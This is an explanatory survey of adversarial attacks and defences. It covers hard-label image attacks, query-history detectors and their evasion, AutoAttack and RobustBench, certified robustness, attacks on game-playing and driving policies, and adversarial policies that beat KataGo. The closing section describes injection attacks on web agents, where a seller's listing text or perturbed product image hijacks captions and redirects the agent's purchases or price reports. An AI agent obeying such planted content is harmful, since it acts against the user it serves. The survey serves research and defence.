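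Guo and colleagues took the first two rows from other papers, so the test conditions may differ. The ratio also reflects how inefficient the early label-only attacks were. HopSkipJump's median of 2.30 after 5,000 queries suggests that attacks that see only labels need closer to a few times as many queries as attacks that see scores, although the comparison is rough because it sets medians against averages on different images.

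Later attacks needed even fewer queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARS-OPT, which adds momentum to the search over directions. It estimates the slope at a point slightly ahead of the current direction, predicted from its past steps. A version called ARS-OPT-S draws its random changes from a smaller space of 56×56 pixels. Another version, PARS-OPT, also tries directions derived from the gradients of other networks.

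The table shows average ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that also searches a smaller space, and Swin is a vision transformer.

| Attack | Inception v4, 2,000 queries | Inception v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
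| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT, two other networks | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Xu and colleagues claim better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks. For untargeted attacks on Inception v4, that claim depends on help from other networks, since QEBA beat ARS-OPT-S, which uses none, at every number of queries they tested. Momentum made a clearer difference in targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries, the average perturbation size for ARS-OPT-S was 7.38 on Inception v4 and 3.79 on Swin, compared with 19.52 and 12.75 for HopSkipJump. The paper's proof of faster convergence assumes that the distance to the decision boundary is a smooth, convex function of the perturbation's direction, which may not hold for a deep network.

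Attacks like RayS usually begin by raising every pixel value. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the first direction from the frequencies in the image, which takes no queries, and keep connected regions together when flipping signs. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, including on commercial services and especially when queries are few.

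### Defences that watch the queries

A label-only attack submits thousands of very similar images, and the owner of a service can look for them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of queries to detect an attack in progress. A trained network turns each image into a short vector, and the detector raises an alarm if a new vector is too close to several stored ones. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises this detector because its developers had tested it only on small images and it cleared its history after each alarm. It therefore caught only a small share of an attack's queries, and a persistent attacker could continue from other accounts.

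Blacklight instead computes several short fingerprints for each image and compares them with those of earlier queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that such defences have reduced the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0 per cent. They could also detect someone training a substitute network, because Jacobian-based augmentation produces similar images. A transfer attack that submits only one finished image leaves them no similar queries to compare.

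Another method checks for repeated queries near the decision boundary, where the two highest probabilities are almost equal. HopSkipJump has to query there. "HopSkipJumpAttack: A Query-Efficient Decision-Based Attack" suggests that adding an "unknown" class for uncertain images might also hinder the attack.

Harmless users can also submit similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which a similarity detector may flag as an attack. A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms but makes it easier for attackers to avoid detection. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that attackers who adapt to these defences have made them less effective, and Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks.

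### Do real attackers use these methods?

Researchers who study label-only attacks often call them the most practical kind because many systems hide their scores. But Clarifai, which Brendel and colleagues attacked, did return scores, and their attack didn't use them. A self-driving car is a better example of a system that reveals only its decisions, though an attacker can't easily show it 10,000 versions of the same sign without owning a similar car.

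Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question whether real attackers need tiny perturbations. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can often make obvious changes to it or choose a different one. If each banned picture has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone with 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through without an attack algorithm.

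*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from actual incidents that attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams therefore give defences against adversarial examples a low priority. In one of its case studies, phishing pages evaded a deployed commercial image-based detector through tricks such as blurred or cropped company logos, which did not require an optimised perturbation. The attacks on Clarifai and Google, by contrast, were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the services were vulnerable but are not evidence that criminals exploited them.

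The incidents are good evidence of what attackers do when simple tricks work, but weaker evidence of what they would do if filters could catch those tricks. A successful attack with an invisible perturbation might also never be discovered.

A common reply is that small perturbations test a model's reliability whether or not criminals use them. Similarly, Brendel and colleagues study such perturbations because they expose differences between how people and machines process images. This is a sound reason to measure robustness, but a model that fails the test may still rarely fail in ordinary use, since random noise causes far fewer errors than perturbations chosen by an attack.

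## AutoAttack and RobustBench: measuring robustness with several attacks

Robust accuracy measured with a single attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack might break some of the images that survived. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that most papers on defences relied on PGD or weaker attacks, often with badly chosen settings. Even papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could still test robustness poorly.

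Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model. Two are new versions of PGD. The others are FAB, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients.

### A step size that adjusts itself

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps explore the permitted region quickly but overshoot peaks of the loss, while small steps climb a nearby peak and may miss higher ones. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, so running PGD for longer hardly strengthened the attack.

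Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. At set checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
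- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there either.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the best image found so far. With a budget of 8/255, for example, the first steps have size 16/255. If only 15 of the first 22 steps (68 per cent) raise the loss, the attack returns to its best image and continues with steps of 8/255. Each step also keeps some of the previous step's direction, as in the momentum attacks used for transfer. The user chooses only the number of steps, and a longer run uses more of them to explore.

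### A loss that ignores scale

The usual PGD loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. When the logits are very large, the gradient of this loss can round to zero, as happens with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD was useless against it until they divided the logits by a constant.

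They replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃).

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. If an image shows a cat and the logits are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the loss unchanged. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier's prediction is correct and is positive when it is wrong.

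AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which puts the target's logit in the numerator and replaces z₃ with the average of z₃ and z₄. Without the averaging, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the target was the third-ranked class, and the loss would stay at −1.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, the best fixed-step PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8 per cent with cross-entropy and 50.5 per cent with DLR. APGD lowered these to 54.0 and 48.5 per cent. The logit gap from the Carlini–Wagner attack did almost as well as DLR on average, but it was up to 21 points worse on some networks and never more than 5 points better.

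### Counting the worst case for each image

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in turn, and each attack receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly:

| Attack | Images received | Images broken | Images left | Left if run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 90 | 35 | 55 | 55 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 55 | 8 | 47 | 49 |
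| FAB, targeted | 47 | 1 | 46 | 50 |
| Square Attack | 46 | 2 | 44 | 56 |

The robust accuracy is 44 per cent, lower than the accuracy under any single attack, because the four attacks break partly different images. Averaging the accuracies under the four attacks would give 52.5 per cent, which is meaningless as a measure of security because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, drew criticism for averaging in this way. The order of the attacks affects only the running time.

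Each targeted attack runs for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. Square Attack has a budget of 5,000 queries. An image that is still classified correctly after all the attacks has withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps and Square Attack's random search.

### Earlier claims, retested

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one network. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, the original paper's figure was only 0.03 points lower than theirs, and it came from a test with 180 restarts of PGD, which required much more computation.

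The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for five CIFAR-10 defences, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 |
| Neural level sets | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
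| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |

Each attack except APGD with DLR fails badly on at least one of these networks. FAB did not break a single image of the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, while Square Attack broke most of them. Mądry's network lost little and ended up ahead of several newer defences that had claimed to be better. (Croce and Hein list its reported accuracy as 47.0 per cent, although the original paper had already measured 45.8.)

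On 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at exactly 8/255, adding the other three attacks to APGD with DLR lowered the measured accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. The other three are mainly useful against unusual defences, though on MNIST Square Attack was the strongest of the four on most networks. Some researchers now leave out part of the suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak to matter and uses a quarter of the test images, which gives accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the full test.

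### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned these tests into a public leaderboard with fixed budgets, including 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves.

They exclude three kinds of classifier:

- those whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the input
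- those that make random choices while classifying
- those that run an optimisation loop while classifying

The three kinds of defence that RobustBench excludes match the three forms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues described. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences usually make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably for all of them. They admit that the exclusion may bias the leaderboard, since it would leave out an effective defence that uses randomness or runs an optimization loop.

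The leaderboard has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which records the result of any stronger attack found. AutoAttack also gives a warning of possible gradient masking when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. The k-winners-take-all network prompted this rule. Its robust accuracy fell from 18.5 to 7.4 per cent when Square Attack was run 30 times instead of once.

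Collecting so many networks also revealed side effects of robust training. Most of the ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities suggested. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for an ordinary network. Robustness also varied between classes and was especially low for "deer".

### The best networks so far

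As of April 2026, the highest known robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench was 73.71 per cent at 8/255, with 93.68 per cent accuracy on clean images. The table shows how the figures have risen.

| Training | Year published | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
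| With extra unlabelled photographs | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| With 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Scaling laws describe how performance changes with the size of the network and the amount of data. The leaderboard suggests that size alone brings diminishing returns. A smaller network from the same study, also trained with 300 million synthetic images, reached 71.59 per cent. The larger one has roughly 4.6 times as many weights and scored 2.1 points higher. In an earlier series of networks, each trained with one million synthetic images, a sevenfold increase in weights raised robust accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent, and a further 50 per cent increase raised it only to 64.6.

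The 2024 study also includes an evaluation with people. Robust accuracy is calculated on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes what a person would see. If people cannot recognise some of the attacked images either, 100 per cent robust accuracy is the wrong goal.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four strong ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The most robust, a Swin-L transformer, has an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on clean images and 62.3 per cent under AutoAttack. A ResNet-50 that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had 63.4 and 27.6 per cent. PGD with 100 steps would still overstate the robust accuracy of the four newer networks by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points.

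*VanillaBench* reports that robust networks lose an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞ and 8.5 for ImageNet, compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small norm-bounded changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved, and argue that attacks on language models are even harder to define, solve and evaluate. Progress on the toy problem is at least measurable, but after years of work the best CIFAR-10 network still fails on about one image in four under changes meant to leave the picture recognisable.

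A network with a high robustness score can still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks gave different labels, for example "lion" and "race car", and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network's labels matched people's choices about half the time on pictures made to split it from another network. The average for the pair had to be 50 per cent, because each person's choice matched exactly one of the two networks. A better test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their labels matched participants' choices 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

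### Attacks designed for one defence

AutoAttack is fixed, so a defence can defeat it without being robust, whether or not its designers intend this. An adaptive attack starts from the details of one defence and goes for its weak point. The RobustBench leaderboard records several:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive attack | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the best 2024 network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Used an approximate gradient for the added part |
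| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | The same |
| Neural ODE block, added to a 2021 network | 71.28% | 64.20% | Transferred examples from the 2021 network |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Restarted Square Attack 30 times |

Under AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse appears to raise the 2024 network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, but the whole gain disappears under the adaptive attack. Benchmarks that use only the AutoAttack column don't show this, so *VanillaBench* lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network.

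Of the leaderboard's 98 defended networks, only these four have a best known figure more than one point below AutoAttack's. This is good evidence that the suite works well on ordinary adversarially trained networks. The evidence is weaker for unusual defences, because the entry rules exclude many of them and perhaps nobody has tried a tailored attack on the rest.

Attacks must be adapted to test randomised defences. Croce and Hein averaged each APGD gradient over 20 computations and let Square Attack keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 queries. They dropped FAB because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness stops them from fooling the classifier. In all nine tests of randomised classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than reported, and in one case it fell from 47.6 to 9.9 per cent.

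Robust accuracy is hard to define for models with randomized defenses, because they can classify the same image correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. If a model classifies an altered image correctly 90 per cent of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65 per cent chance of at least one error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) describes both problems.

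Adaptive attacks take an expert a lot of time, so *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without human help. One agent broke 75 per cent of defences written as exercises but only 13 per cent of those in real research code. An agent with a stronger model broke fewer of the exercises, 54 per cent, but more of the real defences, 21 per cent, so success on exercises is a poor guide to success on real code. The figures date from March 2025 and may well understate what newer models can do.

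### Better versions of known attacks

An attack can also fail because of how it is implemented. *AttackBench* tested about 100 implementations in more than 800 configurations and found faults that kept many from finding smaller perturbations or from running at all. Two papers that report results for "PGD" or "DeepFool" may therefore have used attacks of quite different strength.

New attacks are also hard to compare because researchers have tested so many on Mądry's networks. By the time Croce and colleagues wrote, the best two results on the CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 points. They warn that attacks may have become specialised to a few such networks, and recommend testing on many.

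*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats JSMA, DeepFool, PGD and other attacks as combinations of interchangeable parts. Some parts change the image directly, such as a random starting point. Others change the gradient before the attack uses it, such as JSMA's saliency map. Most parts work together, so an attacker could give JSMA the random start of PGD. Combining every option produces many attacks, most of them new. AutoAttack combines whole attacks and keeps the best result for each image, whereas this approach builds new attacks from their parts. APGD is an example of such an attack, since it joins PGD's projection to momentum and a new loss.

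### Proofs instead of attacks

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a particular image. The proof is simple for a linear classifier. Suppose the correct class leads by 3, and the absolute values of the weights behind that lead add up to 200. If each pixel can change by at most 0.01, the lead can fall by at most 0.01 × 200 = 2, so no possible attack within this budget can change the label.

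One method for deep networks calculates the range of values that each internal number could take, layer by layer. These ranges tend to become too wide. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1, then a − a is always 0, but treating the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. The proof can therefore fail on an image that is safe. Another method, randomised smoothing, takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. A small perturbation can shift only a limited share of the votes, so a large enough majority is safe. Because the votes come from a random sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

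Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The true robust accuracy cannot be lower. One certified CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24 per cent at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64 per cent under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. A network trained with the same aim on MNIST has a certified accuracy of 93.32 per cent at a budget of 0.3 and an accuracy of 93.96 per cent under AutoAttack.

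The bounds are this close because the networks were built to make proofs easy. For networks not trained for certification, the provable robust accuracy is often far below the true value. Designing the CIFAR-10 network for provability also greatly reduced its accuracy on clean images, to 44.73 per cent. The best adversarially trained network classifies more than twice as many clean images correctly and keeps 73.71 per cent accuracy under the strongest known attack, but nobody has proved that figure, so a better attack could lower it.

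## From classifiers to agents

A classifier's wrong answer causes harm only when someone acts on it, whereas an agent chooses actions itself, such as moving a paddle in a video game, braking a car or clicking a button on a web page. Many agents contain neural networks similar to those in image classifiers, and in 2017 researchers began to test whether the same perturbations would change the agents' actions.

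### Perturbing the screen of a video game

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, such as points in a game. The trained network, called a policy, takes an observation and gives each possible action a weight. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies for four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. Each policy received the last four frames in greyscale at 84×84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1, and the attack used FGSM to alter these numbers at every step.

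FGSM changes an image to push a model away from the correct answer, but a frame of a game isn't labelled with a correct action. Huang and colleagues used the action the policy itself ranked highest, which assumes that the policy plays well. DQN, one of the three training algorithms they compared, produces policies that always take the action with the highest estimated value. A tiny change to the image usually leaves that action the same, so the gradient is zero. For these policies, the attack computed gradients through a softmax of the estimated values instead.

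In many cases, changing each pixel value by at most 0.001 cut the policy's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the change disappears when the frame is stored as an ordinary 8-bit image. An attacker would therefore need access to the numbers inside the program, because altering the picture on the screen could not produce so small a change.

A second version of the attack limited the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes. The same 0.001 per value gives a total of about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. This version reduced scores the most. In one Pong frame, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

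DQN policies were more vulnerable than those trained with TRPO or A3C, although Huang and colleagues had at most three policies for each game and algorithm. Perturbations did less damage when the attacker computed them on a different policy trained with the same algorithm, and least when the algorithm also differed, but in most games they still lowered the score significantly. ℓ1 perturbations transferred between algorithms nearly as well as they worked with full access to the target policy.

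### When one mistake leads to the next

Misclassifying one test image has no effect on the next. In a game, a wrong move changes the next frame, and the policy has to act from a worse position. A single error can therefore have serious consequences, but it can also be harmless. If the paddle moves the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the screen, the policy has time to correct it.

In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used this to attack less often. An attacker can perturb each frame or leave it alone, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible schedules for a game of 100 steps. Instead of searching for the best schedule, they attack when the gap between the policy's highest and lowest action probabilities exceeds a threshold. Suppose the probabilities of "up", "stay" and "down" are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 as the ball arrives, and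 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 while it is far away. The gaps are 0.88 and 0.05, so with a threshold of 0.5 the attacker perturbs only the frame where the ball arrives. The Carlini–Wagner attack generates the perturbation, with the least likely action as its target.

Across five Atari games, perturbing an average of 25 per cent of the frames reduced the score as much as perturbing all of them. Occasional perturbations are also harder to detect.

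Lin and colleagues' second attack tries to steer the agent to a chosen state. One network predicts future frames from a series of actions, and a planner searches for a series that ends near the target. The attacker perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first planned action, then plans again from the next frame. When the target was less than 40 steps away, the agent ended up near it more than 70 per cent of the time in three of the five games. The other two games have many randomly moving enemies, which made the predictions less accurate. The figure probably overstates the attacker's control, because the targets were states that random play had reached, and an unattacked agent would sometimes finish close to one anyway.

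Later work designed both attacks and defences explicitly around total reward. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) describes an attack that tries to minimise expected reward and a form of adversarial training that raises the worst-case reward. The resulting Atari policies were more robust than those from earlier defences. But such training may partly move the weakness elsewhere. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) reports that the smallest perturbations that work on adversarially trained policies are concentrated at lower frequencies, which suggests that these policies are more sensitive to smooth changes across the image.

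### Errors in driving systems

Cars are the usual example of why such attacks matter. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the network in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. The researchers altered only the part of each frame showing that car. At distances up to 20 metres, APGD changed the estimate by an average of 34.45 metres, FGSM by 18.34 and random noise by 0.30. Beyond 20 metres, APGD changed it by about 8 metres on average, probably because a distant car covers fewer pixels.

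An error of 34 metres could make a car accelerate when it should brake. But Chen and colleagues measured the error on recorded videos, where the car cannot respond to it. On a road, each wrong response would change what the camera recorded next, and the attack would have to keep working as the gap closed.

One defence, which randomly resizes or pads the image or adds noise to it, cut APGD's effect at short range to about 5 metres. But with this defence, errors averaged about 12 metres for cars 40 to 60 metres away and about 21 metres for cars 60 to 80 metres away. Similar errors appeared when random noise replaced the attack, so the defence itself was probably the cause.

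Chen and colleagues' other test is less convincing. On a stop-sign detector, random noise lowered a standard accuracy score to 70.5 out of 100, while APGD left it at 95.1. They attribute this to the task being simple, with only one class. But an optimised attack that does less damage than random noise probably isn't working properly.

Detection scores may also be a poor guide to danger. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) measures attacks' effect on driving safety and finds that it does not track the loss of detection precision. Missing a car directly ahead is far more dangerous than missing one parked across the street.

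### Opponents that win by lying down

An attacker usually cannot edit what another agent's sensors record. A driver, for example, can only move their own car. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues asked whether an attacker could defeat a policy through its behavior alone. They used simulated contests between two robots, whose policies had learned by playing against older versions of their opponents. Each policy received the opponent's joint positions as numbers instead of an image.

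The attacker kept one robot's policy fixed and trained the other robot to beat it, without access to the fixed policy's weights. This took less than 3 per cent as many training steps as the fixed policy had needed. In one game, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

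Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's movements from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner receives the blocker's position | Runner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

As expected, the runner did worse against the ordinary blocker when it could not observe the blocker's position. But with the adversary's position hidden, the runner won almost every time, so the adversary must have won through what the runner observed. Unusual behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner, because blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1 per cent of the time.

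The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses immediately. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, which beat one opponent 88 per cent of the time but did worse than ordinary wrestlers against two others. The attack did worse still when both robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that it needs many observed values to manipulate, and the four-legged robots have fewer joints. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the test does not show which difference weakened the attack.

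Training the runner against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first. The new adversary tripped the runner instead of confusing it, which is some evidence that the defence removed the original weakness.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

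The simulated robots were not especially skilled, so a stronger policy might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it completely. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

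Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. They trained an adversary on games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and then using stronger ones. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. A rule against early passing stopped this attack completely.

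A second adversary, trained against the program with this rule, found a more serious flaw. It lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

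The adversary loses to amateur Go players. It also transferred badly to other strong programs, winning only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Its strategy transferred much better. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Other people have used the strategy to beat several other leading programs.

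KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but retrained adversaries won again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which also lost to ring attacks.

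| KataGo's defence | New adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger group | 65,536 | 56% |
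| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of the defences withstands a newly trained adversary, though the defences did help. Undefended KataGo lost 82 per cent of 50 games even with a million visits per move, while the two defended versions tested at 65,536 visits lost 42 and 56 per cent. These versions are far stronger than any human, but they still lose about half their games to a trick that novices can learn to avoid. Training KataGo to resist one ring attack did not make it resist the next, even though the attacks look much alike to a person.

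Go should have been a favourable case for defence, because the attacker can make only legal moves and better resistance to attack does not conflict with better play. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that practises against itself rarely meets a strategy it would not choose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

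### How far the comparison with images goes

Adversarial policies are not strictly adversarial examples, because there is no original input to perturb. There is also no perturbation budget, since the attacker may do anything the rules of the game allow. The adversary has to keep its plan working over hundreds of moves as the opponent responds. Finding an adversarial policy can take thousands of GPU-days, while many image attacks take seconds or less. Unlike FGSM, the ring attack is something a person can learn and carry out from memory.

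With both image classifiers and KataGo, an optimiser searches for the weaknesses of one fixed model and finds failures that ordinary use seldom reveals. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the ring weakness. In both cases, training against a known attack protects mainly against that attack. Both attacks also fail against people, who still recognise the perturbed panda and, even as amateurs, beat the adversary that defeats KataGo.

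### Images that redirect web agents

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. Developers turn one into an agent by feeding it screenshots and converting its replies into clicks and keystrokes. This gives attackers a new goal, since an altered image could make the agent take an action its user never requested.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents 200 test cases on simulated shopping, classified-advert and forum sites. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who controls one product image or a piece of text in their own listing. They might try to make the agent report a false price or put their product in the basket. Changes to the image were limited to 16/256 in ℓ∞, which Wu and colleagues call imperceptible, although changes of that size are often visible. The image covered less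 than 5 per cent of the page.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose weights are private. Some agents also use a captioner, a model that describes each image in words.

| What the attacker changes | Route to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Instructions in the listing | 40% |
| Image | Open captioner whose weights the attacker has | 31% |
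| Image | Transfer to GPT-4o, which writes the captions itself | 19% |
| Image | Transfer to GPT-4o, which uses only the screenshot | 10% |

The captioner made the image attack much easier. An attacker with its weights could insert their own text into 92 per cent of the captions, and the agent often acted on it. Without an open captioner, the attacker had to rely on transfer from other models. Each test began on the page with the attacker's content, so the rates don't account for the chance that an agent never visits that page.

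Adding a second component to check the agent's work can lower or raise an attack's success rate. When an evaluator reviewed the agent's actions using clean captions, the captioner attack's success rate fell from 31 to 25 per cent. When the evaluator received the same altered captions as the agent, the rate rose to 36 per cent, partly because the evaluator rejected some correct actions and recommended the attacker's goal. The pattern was the same for an agent that compared several possible actions before choosing one, with a success rate of 26 per cent using clean captions and 38 per cent using altered ones.

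Warning the model in its instructions to ignore suspicious content did not reduce the attack's success. The attack almost never succeeded when GPT-4o described each image separately and overrode captions that disagreed, but this takes many extra calls to the model because many pages have more than ten images. An attacker could also target the check, since transferred images had corrupted 38 per cent of GPT-4o's own captions.

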